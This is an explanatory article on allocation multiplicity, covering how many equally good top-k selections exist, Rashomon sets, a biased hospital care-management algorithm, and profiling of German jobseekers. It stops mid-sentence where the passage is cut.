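# Allocation multiplicity: equally good ways to select people for a limited number of places, and how many of them top-k selection finds

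## What is allocation multiplicity, and where does the idea come from?

Allocation multiplicity is the existence of more than one equally good way to give out a limited number of places. It arises when more people qualify for something, such as a job or a hospital programme, than can have it. The term comes from *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gives an example of ten people, six of them qualified, competing for five places. Two similarly accurate statistical models score all ten people, and the places go to the five with the highest scores. Each model selects four qualified people, but the two groups differ. They are two of 60 possible groups with exactly four qualified people, all equally good when judged by how many qualified people get in.

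An *allocation* is a set of k people chosen from n candidates. A candidate is *qualified* if they have the trait the programme seeks. For a hospital, that might mean having a chronic illness in the coming year. The institution usually finds out who was qualified only after it has given out the places, so it relies on a *score*, which is a model's estimate, based on a person's records, of the chance that they are qualified. *Top-k selection* gives the k places to the people with the highest scores. Jain and colleagues describe this as standard practice in machine learning.

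*Utility* is the share of selected people who turn out to be qualified (statisticians also call it precision). If k′ of the k selected people are qualified, utility is k′/k, or 4/5 in the example. Before the outcomes are known, we can calculate only the *expected* utility, which is the average score of the people selected. Counting the qualified people afterwards gives the *realised* utility.

The table below fills in the ten-person example with invented scores.

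| Candidate | Qualified? | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | yes | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| C | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E | yes | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| F | yes | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| G | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| H | no | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| I | no | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| J | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Top-k selection gives the places to A, B, C, D and G under model 1, and to C, D, E, F and G under model 2. Accuracy offers no reason to prefer either model. The usual yardstick is *loss*, a number for how far a model's scores fall from the truth, where lower is better. One common version, cross-entropy loss, takes the probability that the model gave to what actually happened to each person, and averages the negative logarithms. Model 2 only swaps the scores of A and B with those of E and F. All four are qualified, so the loss is 0.41 for both models.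 (A real developer could not calculate this for the candidates themselves, and would use past cases where the answer is known.)

The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models of a given kind, such as linear models or neural networks with one particular architecture, whose loss is close to that of the best one. A model p belongs to it if L(p) ≤ L(p₀) + ε, where L is the loss, p₀ is the best model and ε is a small tolerance. When models in this set give the same person different predictions, researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Candidate B, who gets 0.85 from one model and 0.40 from the other, is an example.

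### Good models, conflicting predictions and good selections

In the example, several good models, several predictions for one person and several good selections all turn up together. They can also come apart.

Two equally good models can make the same prediction for everyone. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) illustrates this with two classifiers whose predictions match for every person in the data and which differ only in the feature they rely on. That difference makes the predictions harder to explain, but it doesn't change any candidate's result.

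Conflicting predictions also don't always change who gets a place. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), show two classifiers that agree on every yes-or-no answer, even though one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. Top-k selection uses only the order of the scores. If model 1 gave A a score of 0.70 instead of 0.90, the same five people would get in.

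Good selections can exist however many models there are, even if there are none. For example, four of the five people in the allocation A, B, E, F and J are qualified, so it has the same realised utility as the other two. Neither model selects it, because J has the lowest score under both. It would also have looked much worse beforehand, because under either model's scores the expected number of qualified people is 2.7, compared with 3.9 for that model's own top five.

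As Jain and colleagues point out, a model can also have a high loss and still put people in a useful order. For example, moving all of model 1's scores close to 0.5 without changing their order raises its loss to about 0.69, roughly the loss from giving everyone a score of 0.5, but the same five people still get the places.

This is why Jain and colleagues define allocation multiplicity without mentioning the Rashomon set. They start from a baseline allocation, which in practice comes from top-k selection with some model, and count the qualified people in it. They then collect every allocation with at least that many qualified people, minus a tolerance Δ. There is allocation multiplicity if the collection has more than one member. Taken literally, this definition also includes allocations that select more qualified people than the baseline. Their counting formula leaves those out, so when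 Δ is zero, an *equal-utility allocation* is one that selects exactly as many qualified people as the baseline.

### The hospital programme

The main evidence on allocation multiplicity comes from data about one hospital's patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) had already drawn on this data to examine a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to fill a "high-risk care management" programme. Such programmes give patients with complex needs extra help, including dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and better-coordinated treatment. They are expensive, so places are scarce. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

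The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. It automatically marked patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the primary care doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrolment. The hospital therefore did not use pure top-k selection, but the doctors' decisions changed the racial make-up of the programme little. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, against 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from each band of scores at the actual enrolment rates.

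The problem was that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs, although the programme was for people with great health needs. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at a given number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to discrimination and mistrust within the health system, as likely reasons. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same score, even though race was not an input to the algorithm. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

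The researchers trained new predictors on the hospital's records, each with a different target, and looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each predictor's scores. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer to test a target that combined health and cost. In the manufacturer's national data, this target reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

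The hospital's bias came from predicting the wrong thing, cost. Allocation multiplicity is a different problem, which would remain even if the model predicted the right thing, because there would still be more qualified people than places. The two problems are connected by the data used to study them. Obermeyer and colleagues could not publish patients' records, so they released a synthetic dataset of artificial records with similar statistical patterns. Jain and colleagues use it to train models that predict chronic illness instead of cost.

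### From Breiman to allocation multiplicity

Interest in equally good models goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) gives the example of choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 possible choices, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman prints three such equations, which share almost no variables. Neural networks behaved similarly. In 100 training runs on simple data, each from a different random start, they reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal error.

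Breiman called this the Rashomon Effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give very different accounts of the same crime. His worry was that if equally accurate equations imply that different variables matter, nobody can learn from just one of them how the world produced the data. Rudin (2025) makes much the same point in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

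Marx and colleagues studied how the choice of model affects the people being classified. They measured how many people get a different prediction under at least one competing model (the problem's *ambiguity*), and how many predictions could change at most if a developer swapped one model for another (its *discrepancy*). Their smallest example has 100 people in four groups of 25. No linear classifier can classify all four groups correctly, and four classifiers tie for best, each wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and all 100 people's predictions depend on which of the four is chosen.

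Real data gave less extreme but still large figures. On records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction from the best one for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the predictions for 44% of people.

Those measures don't limit the number of places. One accurate classifier might classify 300 people as positive and another 500, and much of the disagreement would then be about how many people to select, not which ones. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) avoided this by fixing the number of places and comparing only who is in the top k. Their *top-k ambiguity* is the share of people whose selection changes under at least one model in the Rashomon set. If the two models in the table above were the whole set, it would be 40%, since A, B,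 E and F are each selected by only one of them. On the synthetic hospital data, they found that the choice of what to predict can change more selections than the choice among near-best models of a single target.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues still started from the models and asked which people some models would select and others would not. Jain and colleagues instead started from all the selections that would serve the programme equally well, and asked how many of them the models produce. They did this because, they argue, several benefits that other researchers had credited to the Rashomon set depend on finding different selections when places are scarce. These benefits are less discriminatory models with no loss of accuracy, fewer people whom every institution rejects, and fairer decisions from combining models. A thousand models that select the same five people for the programme offer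 no more choice than one. In their hospital experiments, the models produced a poor sample of the possible selections.

Allocation multiplicity is a new concept. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers on multiplicity in machine learning and classed 35% of them as work on predictive multiplicity. They list allocation multiplicity among the forms that have had little attention, and cite only the work of Jain and colleagues on it.

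### What the definition simplifies

Jain and colleagues treat each person as either qualified or unqualified. With a cut-off of one chronic illness, a patient with one and a patient with six are equally qualified, so swapping them leaves utility unchanged.

They also assume that every qualified person benefits equally from a place. Under that assumption, it matters little how benefits and losses are counted. Suppose each qualified person selected adds a benefit b and each unqualified person adds a loss c. The total is bk′ − c(k − k′), which equals (b + c)k′ − ck. Since k is fixed, ranking allocations by this total is the same as ranking them by k′, the number of qualified people selected.

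The score is also a simplification because it predicts need rather than how much the programme would help. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems similarly assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Jain and colleagues say that allocation multiplicity may still arise if an institution predicts the programme's effect instead, provided that many people would gain similar amounts.

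The number of equally good selections depends heavily on that proviso. Suppose candidate C would gain twice as much from a place as any other qualified person. Of the 60 allocations that tied before, the 40 that include C are now better than the 20 that do not. If all six qualified people would gain different amounts, allocations will generally tie exactly only if they contain the same four qualified people and differ in the fifth, unqualified person. How many more allocations count as equally good depends on how large a loss of benefit the institution is willing to disregard.

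## How many equally good selections are there?

When candidates are either qualified or not, the utility of an allocation depends only on how many qualified people it includes, so allocations with the same number are equally good. An allocation with k′ qualified people consists of k′ of the n′ qualified candidates and k − k′ of the n − n′ unqualified ones. These two groups can be chosen independently, so the number of such allocations is the number of ways to choose the first group times the number of ways to choose the second.

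The number of ways to choose r people from m, ignoring order, is the binomial coefficient C(m, r) = m!/(r!(m − r)!), where m! means m × (m − 1) × … × 1. In the ten-person example, there are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four of the six qualified candidates, and C(4, 1) = 4 ways to choose one of the four unqualified ones. Multiplying them gives the 60 allocations that Jain and colleagues report.

If it doesn't matter who is qualified, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to give five places to ten people. The same multiplication sorts all 252 by utility:

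| Qualified people selected | Utility | Ways to choose them | Ways to fill the other places | Allocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

An institution might also accept a slightly worse result. If it is willing to select up to Δ fewer qualified people than the baseline, the count becomes a sum:

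Σ C(n′, i) × C(n − n′, k − i), for i from k′ − Δ to k′.

In the example, a tolerance of one person gives 120 + 60 = 180 allocations.

This formula comes from Jain and colleagues. Unlike their definition, it leaves out allocations that have higher utility than the baseline. With no tolerance, the definition gives 66 allocations in the ten-person case and the formula gives 60. The six that the formula omits consist entirely of qualified people. To match the definition, the sum would have to run up to the smaller of k and n′. The formula's count fits the phrase "equal-utility" better, because an institution that could recognise one of the six would prefer it to any of the 60.

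### When the count is largest

The numbers grow quickly with the size of the pool. For 25 places among 100 people, half of them qualified, Jain and colleagues put the count at about 2 × 10¹⁹ when utility is 0.85. (Strictly, 25 places can't give a utility of exactly 0.85. Selecting 21 qualified people gives 0.84 and a count of 1.6 × 10¹⁹, which rounds to the published figure.)

The count also depends heavily on how good the baseline is. For the same pool and the same 25 places, the formula gives:

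| Qualified people selected | Utility | Equal-utility allocations |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.52 | 4.3 × 10²² |
| 15 | 0.60 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| 18 | 0.72 | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 21 | 0.84 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 23 | 0.92 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |

Filling the places at random would select 12.5 qualified people on average, and the number of equally good selections is largest with 12 or 13. Each additional qualified person beyond 13 lowers it. For example, going from 20 to 21 multiplies the number of ways to choose the qualified people by 1.4, but it leaves four places for unqualified people instead of five, which reduces the number of ways to fill those places from about 2.1 million to 230,300.

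A large count therefore doesn't show that the model that set the baseline is a good one. If 84 of the 100 people were qualified, filling 25 places with 21 qualified people would be no better than chance, and about 6 × 10²² allocations would do equally well. The count also depends on the number of places. The total number of allocations, C(n, k), is largest when there are places for half the pool, and small when there are places for only a few people or for nearly everyone.

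### A pool of 1,000 patients

In a case the size of Jain and colleagues' hospital experiment, 1,000 patients compete for 250 places. Suppose 320 of them are qualified and the baseline selects 219 of those, for a utility of 219/250, or 0.876. The other 31 places go to unqualified patients, of whom there are 680. There are about 2.2 × 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the 219 qualified patients and 3.9 × 10⁵³ ways to choose the 31 unqualified ones, so about 8.4 × 10¹³⁸ allocations have the same utility.

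Even so, they are a tiny fraction of the possible allocations. There are about 4.8 × 10²⁴² ways to choose 250 people from 1,000, so only about one in 6 × 10¹⁰³ matches the baseline. A hospital that filled the places at random would select about 80 qualified patients and almost never reach 219.

The mismatch between the definition and the formula hardly changes the total here, because allocations with more than 219 qualified patients would add about 2%. Those allocations do, though, include about 5 × 10⁷¹ in which all 250 patients are qualified.

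Tolerating a small loss of utility increases the count far more. About 44 times as many allocations select 218 qualified patients as select 219. If the hospital is willing to select up to two fewer qualified patients, which lowers utility by at most 0.008, the count rises to about 1.6 × 10¹⁴². Nearly 98% of those allocations select only 217, so a hospital that chose one at random would almost certainly incur the full loss.

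A similar result holds for models. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, treat each of the 2ᴺ possible lists of yes-or-no predictions for N people as a model, whether or not any training method would produce it. They keep the models whose expected accuracy is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. For large N, the number they keep grows roughly like Bᴺ, where B is 1 when ε is zero and rises towards 2 as ε increases. When ε is small, the average model in the set falls short of the best possible accuracy by almost ε. They therefore advise companies looking for fairer models to set the largest tolerance they can accept, and to be prepared for the model they find to lose that much accuracy.

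### Drawing an allocation at random

Drawing one of the 8.4 × 10¹³⁸ equal-utility allocations uniformly at random amounts to drawing 219 of the 320 qualified patients and, separately, 31 of the 680 unqualified ones. A qualified patient then gets a place with probability k′/n′ = 219/320 ≈ 0.68, and an unqualified patient with probability (k − k′)/(n − n′) = 31/680 ≈ 0.046.

The hospital could hold this draw only if it already knew which patients were qualified, so the draw is a standard of comparison, not a policy the hospital could adopt. In the ten-person example, top-k selection with model 1 always selects A and never selects E, although both are qualified. Of the 60 equal-utility allocations, 40 include A and 40 include E, so a random draw gives each of them a two-thirds chance. Each unqualified candidate appears in 15 of the 60, which gives them a one-in-four chance.

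The selection probabilities also determine how much two random allocations tend to agree. *Pairwise consistency* is the probability that a person gets the same outcome under two allocations drawn at random from a set, averaged over everyone in the pool. Jain and colleagues adapted it from self-consistency, a measure in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Self-consistency is the probability that two models trained by the same process on different samples of the data make the same prediction about a person. Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with 100 models that predict reoffending. The models all agree about one person, whose self-consistency is 1, and split evenly over another, whose self-consistency is about 0.5, the lowest possible value.

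Suppose a person gets a place with probability p in each of two independent draws. Both draws select them with probability p², and both reject them with probability (1 − p)². The chance of the same outcome is the sum of these, which simplifies to 1 − 2p(1 − p). For the hospital-sized case:

- For a qualified patient, p = 0.684 and the chance of the same outcome is 0.57.
- For an unqualified patient, p = 0.046 and the chance is 0.91.
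- Qualified patients make up 32% of the pool, so the average is 0.32 × 0.57 + 0.68 × 0.91 = 0.80.

This reproduces the pairwise consistency of 0.80 that Jain and colleagues report for random equal-utility allocations. The figure therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the pool, the number of places, the number of qualified people and how many of them are selected, and calculating it requires no information about any model.

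Most of the agreement behind a consistency of 0.80 comes from patients who miss out both times. On average, two random equal-utility allocations have 151 patients in common and leave out the same 651. Each also selects 99 patients the other doesn't, so about 40% of the places go to different people. For comparison, two selections of 250 people drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of who is qualified, have an expected consistency of 0.625. Two selections with nobody in common would still score 0.5, because both would reject the same 500 people.

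The average also hides the difference between the two kinds of patient. The qualified patients, whom the programme is for, have a consistency of 0.57, not far above the 0.5 that a coin toss would give. Consistency also doesn't measure quality, since a training process can be perfectly self-consistent and still wrong, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

### What a large count leaves open

A huge number of allocations can still be very similar. Suppose 200 of the 250 places always went to the same patients, and the last 50 could go to any 50 of 100 others. There would be about 10²⁹ possible allocations, but any two would have at least 200 patients in common. Dai and colleagues found something comparable in a health dataset with 184,308 records. With a tolerance of two percentage points of accuracy, the set of possible models was extremely large, but on average a model in it differed from the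 best one on only about 5% of people. In a much smaller dataset on credit applicants, the figure was 12%. To find out how much the alternatives differ, a researcher has to measure their overlap, for example with pairwise consistency.

The count also doesn't show that the alternatives are fairer. Suppose that in the ten-person example A, B, C, G and H are women and the other five are men. Model 1 selects four women and one man, while model 2 selects two women and three men. Of the 60 equal-utility allocations, six include one woman, 24 include two, 24 include three and six include four. Replacing model 1's selection could therefore give any of 48 more balanced ones, but replacing model 2's could give one with four men and one woman. Jain and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that equal-utility allocations can be less fair as well as fairer.

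In a large pool, the most lopsided allocations exist but are rare. Suppose 160 of the 320 qualified patients belong to one group. An equal-utility allocation could include all 160 or as few as 59, but about 97% of them include between 101 and 118. A random draw would therefore select qualified patients from the two groups at about the same rate.

It wouldn't necessarily select the same share of each group, though. If half of one group and a quarter of another were qualified, the probabilities above would give places to about 36% of the first group and 21% of the second. Some people would call this fair because equally qualified patients have equal chances. Others would object to the gap in selection rates. They would have to search for allocations that reduce it, because a random draw would be unlikely to produce one.

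Dai and colleagues reach the same conclusion about models. They compared the fairest model within a given tolerance with models drawn at random from the same set, using the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions as one measure of unfairness. In the credit and health datasets, removing that gap completely lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In a third dataset, on adults' incomes, it lowered accuracy by slightly more than two percentage points. The randomly drawn models were much less fair than the fairest model, but drawing several and choosing the fairest sometimes helped. In the credit data, with a tolerance of two percentage points, choosing the fairest of 40 random models would cut the gap by about 46% compared with the most accurate model.

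A large count also doesn't show that anyone could have identified the alternatives beforehand, because the formula uses n′ and k′, which the institution learns only from the outcomes. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) similarly warn in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a reasonable model may not be able to achieve combinations of accuracy and disparity that look possible once the outcomes are known.

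Expected utility gives a very different count. In Dai and colleagues' analysis, which uses expected accuracy, a tolerance of zero leaves exactly one model, provided that nobody's chance of a positive outcome is exactly 50%. Changing any prediction would then lower expected accuracy at least slightly. Likewise, if no two patients have the same score, only the allocation that top-k selection produces has the highest expected utility. The 8.4 × 10¹³⁸ ties appear because realised utility counts a qualified patient as one, whether their score was 0.95 or 0.15. Before the outcomes are known, replacing the first of those patients with the second would lower the expected number of qualified people selected by 0.8, while replacing a patient who scored 0.51 with one who scored 0.50 would lower it by only 0.01.

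## How do small differences in scores change who gets a place?

Suppose that five people apply for three places, and that two similarly accurate models score them as follows.

| Applicant | Score from model A | Score from model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| W | 0.74 | 0.75 | +0.01 |
| X | 0.702 | 0.698 | −0.004 |
| Y | 0.699 | 0.703 | +0.004 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 |

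Both models select V and W. The third place goes to X under model A and to Y under model B, although no score differs by more than 0.01 between the models. The largest differences don't change who is selected, because those people's scores are too far from the others' for their ranks to change. By model A's scores, giving the third place to Y instead of X lowers the expected number of qualified people among the three by only 0.003. If the institution rounded the scores to two decimal places, X and Y would tie at 0.70 under both models, and it would need another way to choose between them, such as drawing lots.

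### Crossing a fixed cutoff

The simplest case is an institution that selects everyone with a score of at least t, however many people that is. Suppose a person's score is s under one model and s + e under another. They lose their place if s ≥ t but s + e < t, and they gain one if s < t but s + e ≥ t. In both cases the score has to move towards the cutoff, and the change has to be at least as large as the distance to it:

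|s − t| ≤ |e|

X starts 0.002 above the cutoff of 0.70 and falls by 0.004, while Y starts 0.001 below it and rises by 0.004, so both cross it. W starts 0.04 above the cutoff and would need a change four times as large as any in the table to reach it. Similarly, Dai and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no predictions with a cutoff of 0.5, the chance that an equally accurate model gives a person a different prediction depends partly on how certain the original prediction was.

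A fixed cutoff doesn't limit how many people pass. If only Y's score had changed, four people would have scored at least 0.70. Without a limit, disagreements between models are easier to settle. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to help assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo found that many similarly accurate models could exist without disagreeing severely about individual prisoners. For the disagreements that remain, they propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models predicts. The tool sorts prisoners into risk levels by fixed thresholds, so lowering one prisoner's level doesn't raise anyone else's.

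Giving each applicant the higher of their two scores wouldn't settle the competition between X and Y. X would have 0.702 and Y would have 0.703, so X would still miss out.

### Competing for a fixed number of places

When there are k places, the cutoff is the k-th highest score, so it can move when scores change. Everyone who gains a place takes it from someone else. If Y's score rose to 0.703 and X's stayed at 0.702, X could lose the third place to Y.

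The gap between two people's scores matters more than either score alone. If no score changes by more than δ, the gap can shrink by at most 2δ, because one person can move down by δ while the other moves up by δ. If the k-th and (k + 1)-th highest scores are more than 2δ apart, the same k people get places. If they are closer than that, only people within 2δ of the cutoff can get a different result. In the example, δ is 0.01 and the cutoff under model A is 0.702. Y is within 0.02 of the cutoff, but V, W and Z are not.

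People can also affect each other's results just by applying. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) prove in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* that if a programme always fills its places when it has enough applicants, a newcomer must sometimes change at least one existing applicant's result. Under top-k selection, no more than one result changes, because a newcomer who gets in displaces only the selected person with the lowest score. A model that applies a fixed cutoff to each applicant separately therefore can't reproduce the programme's decisions for every possible pool.

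Other ways of selecting people can be less stable. Dong and colleagues give the example of a music programme that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists. It has too few cellists, so it fills its remaining places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the programme may drop two bassists to make room for the cellist and a violinist it had previously rejected, which changes the results of three existing applicants. The researchers also tested predictions of admission to New York City high schools. Accuracy fell as the pool of applicants became less like the one in the training data, and it fell further for schools with less stable selection rules.

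### How many people change places?

The number of people who gain or lose a place depends on how many have scores near the cutoff. Suppose there are 50 people for every 0.01 of score in that region, and switching models moves each score up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. About 25 of the 50 people within 0.01 below the cutoff would then gain places, and about 25 of the 50 within 0.01 above it would lose theirs.

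The answer is the same if the changes vary in size but still average 0.01 when their direction is ignored. Let D be the number of people per unit of score, which is 5,000 here. Someone at a distance u below the cutoff gains a place if their score rises by more than u. Adding up these chances over all distances gives

people gaining places ≈ D × ∫₀^∞ P(e > u) du.

The integral equals the average upward change, with downward changes counted as zero. If the changes are centred on zero, this is half the average absolute change, so the estimate is 5,000 × 0.01/2 = 25 people gaining places. The same calculation gives 25 people losing places. Since the two numbers match, the cutoff barely has to move.

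This estimate assumes that:

- the changes are independent from one person to the next and centred on zero
- they are about the same size on both sides of the cutoff
- scores are spread fairly evenly across the region in which people might cross.

If model B added 0.01 to every score, the order would stay the same and the same people would get places. Changes that are related to group membership create a different problem. Suppose half the people near the cutoff are women, and model B raises every woman's score by 0.01 and lowers every man's by 0.01. About 25 people would still gain places and 25 would lose them, but all the gains would go to women and all the losses to men.

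A person's chance of getting a different outcome falls quickly as their score gets further from the cutoff. If the changes in scores follow a bell curve with an average size of 0.01, someone 0.01 below a fixed cutoff has about a 21% chance of crossing it, and someone 0.03 below has less than a 1% chance.

These exchanges also reduce expected utility very little. With the same bell curve, and if the first model's scores are correct, replacing the 25 people lowers the expected number of qualified people selected by only about 0.4. In general, the loss is D × E[e²]/2, where E[e²] is the average squared change in score. Halving the changes would halve the number of exchanges, to 12 or 13, and cut the loss to a quarter, or about 0.1.

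Twenty-five exchanges would affect 10% of 250 places but only 1% of 2,500. When places are scarcer, the people selected also tend to be more likely to lose them. The table below assumes that scores follow a bell curve and change by an average of one-tenth of their standard deviation.

| Share of applicants selected | Share of places that go to someone else |
|---|---|
| 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 6% |
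| 50% | 4% |

When scores follow a bell curve and a programme selects only the highest scorers, a larger proportion of them score just above the cutoff than if it selected more people.

### Who could change places under some good model?

The estimate above compares two models. Watson-Daniels and colleagues consider every model in the Rashomon set. They call a person *flippable* if at least one model in the set reverses the baseline model's decision about them. Top-k ambiguity, described earlier, is the share of the whole pool who are flippable. A second version is the share of people selected by the baseline model who would lose their place under at least one other model in the set.

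If models A and B made up the whole Rashomon set and A were the baseline, X and Y would be flippable. Ambiguity would be 2/5 (40%) among everyone and 1/3 (33%) among those selected.

The two versions of ambiguity can differ by much more. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and every model agrees on 99 of the people selected. The last place goes to one of 51 people, depending on the model. Ambiguity is then 5.1% over all applicants but only 1% over those selected. Switching from one model to another would change the outcome for at most two people, whereas ambiguity over all applicants counts all 51 whose outcome could change under some switch.

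People are *stable* if they are selected under every model or under none. Watson-Daniels and colleagues argue that stability is a strong justification for a decision, because the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of model. They suggest that if few of the selected people are stable, an institution may need to think harder about which model to use, or whether to use one at all. Stability is less reassuring when all the models share a mistake. For example, every good model of medical costs could give a low score to the same patient whose illness had cost little to treat.

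#### How far can a linear model's scores move?

To identify flippable people exactly, Watson-Daniels and colleagues work with linear models, which calculate a score as a weighted sum of a person's recorded features. They measure loss by the total squared error. Before comparing models, they transform the features so that, across the dataset, each has length one and is at right angles to the others. This doesn't change which predictions are possible, but it gives the Rashomon set a simple shape. If w₀ is the list of weights with the lowest loss, using weights w instead increases the loss by exactly the squared distance between the two lists. The Rashomon set is therefore every w for which

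‖w − w₀‖² ≤ ε.

This is a ball of radius √ε around w₀. (The proposition in the main text of the paper omits the square, but the proof and the computer program include it. With ε = 0.01, leaving it out would shrink the radius from 0.1 to 0.01.)

The radius limits how far the gap between two people's scores can change. If their transformed features are xᵢ and xⱼ, then for every model in the set

gap under w ≤ gap under w₀ + √ε × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

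The gap is person i's score minus person j's. Changing the weights from w₀ to w changes the gap by the dot product of xᵢ − xⱼ and w − w₀, which can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. If person i starts with the lower score, they can tie with person j only if the size of the original gap is at most √ε × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

How likely two people are to swap places depends on how they reached their scores as well as how close those scores are. People with identical records always have identical scores. People with similar records can change order only if their scores are very close, but a larger gap can close between two people who reached their scores in different ways, for example one because of age and the other because of past hospital stays.

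Suppose a linear model with ten weights, including the constant, has a total squared error of 100 on 1,000 people. A tolerance of 1% makes ε equal to 1. After the transformation, the squared lengths of all the people's feature lists add up to ten, so a typical list has a length of about 0.1. If two typical people's lists are at right angles, they are about 0.14 apart, and some model in the set could change the gap between their scores by about 0.14. If two people's lists are only 0.01 apart, the gap can change by at most 0.01. The root-mean-square change in score across all 1,000 people can't exceed about 0.03, but a particular person's score can change by much more.

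#### Finding the flippable people

Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the bound to avoid unnecessary calculation. If at least k people stay ahead of someone under every model in the set, that person can never be selected. For everyone else outside the top k, the researchers find the model that gives the person their highest possible score. If that model puts them in the top k, they are flippable. If it doesn't, they might still be flippable, because other people's scores also differ between models, so another model might rank the person higher.

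They settle the remaining cases with a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The weights can take any values inside the ball. Each competitor also has a yes-or-no variable, which must be 1 if that competitor scores higher than the person being checked. The sum of these variables is the number of people ahead. For someone the baseline model rejected, a solver minimises this sum, and the person is flippable if fewer than k people remain ahead. For someone it selected, the solver maximises the sum, and the person is flippable if k or more people can get ahead. This program searches the Rashomon set directly, whereas earlier methods built a pool of candidate models and kept those that were accurate enough.

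The researchers ran the program on a reduced version of the synthetic hospital data. Ambiguity over the selected rose quickly as they increased the tolerance, then levelled off slightly above 2% when the target was total cost and just above 1% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. So for either target, about 98% or more of the patients selected by the best linear model kept their places under every near-best linear model. Ambiguity would eventually rise again, because a large enough tolerance would allow a model that reverses the order of all the scores.

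### Changing what the model predicts

Institutions often have several reasonable targets to predict. Watson-Daniels and colleagues extend their analysis to *index models*, which predict each target separately and then take a weighted average of the predictions. Similarly, a tool for prioritising housing services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adds together a homeless person's predicted chances of inpatient mental health treatment, a jail booking, and at least four emergency room visits within a year.

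*Multi-target ambiguity* is the share of everyone in the pool whose selection depends on the weights given to the targets. It was nearly 5% in the hospital data, where the three targets were total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic illnesses. The paper compares this with the 1–2% for single targets and concludes that the choice of target matters more. However, the single-target figures are shares of the people selected, not of the whole pool. Converting them to shares of the pool would make them smaller, but they would also have to include the people who could gain places, whom they currently leave out. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much more the choice of target matters.

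When the programme selected the top 10% of patients in the same data, more than half of those selected kept their place whatever the weights. This share grew as the number of places increased, in line with the bell-curve table above.

Changing the target altered the racial composition of the selected group, as in the original study by Obermeyer and colleagues. With 3% of patients selected, the share of Black patients differed by more than ten percentage points between targets, although the shares of total costs and illnesses that the models captured mostly differed by less than five points. The researchers also searched for the weights that would select the most Black patients, and found 95% for chronic illnesses, 5% for total costs and none for avoidable costs. The resulting model still captured each outcome reasonably well.

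### German jobseekers

Employment services in many countries use statistical models to identify people likely to stay unemployed for a long time, so that they can offer help early. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, tested how much the choice of model would matter in Germany, where the public employment service uses such profiling very little. They trained models on administrative records from 2010 to 2015 to predict which periods of unemployment would last more than a year, then applied the models to 89,710 periods that began in 2016.

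Three of their four methods performed about equally well. These were a penalised logistic regression, which limits the size of its weights; a random forest, which combines many separately built decision trees; and gradient boosting, which builds small trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Among the 10% of cases that each model scored highest, the share that became long-term unemployed was 35.1% for the logistic regression, 36.6% for the random forest and 37.2% for gradient boosting.

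Bach and colleagues compared the lists with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of equal length, a Jaccard similarity of J means that a share 2J/(1 + J) of each list also appears on the other. Converting their figures in this way gives the share of places that would go to different cases:
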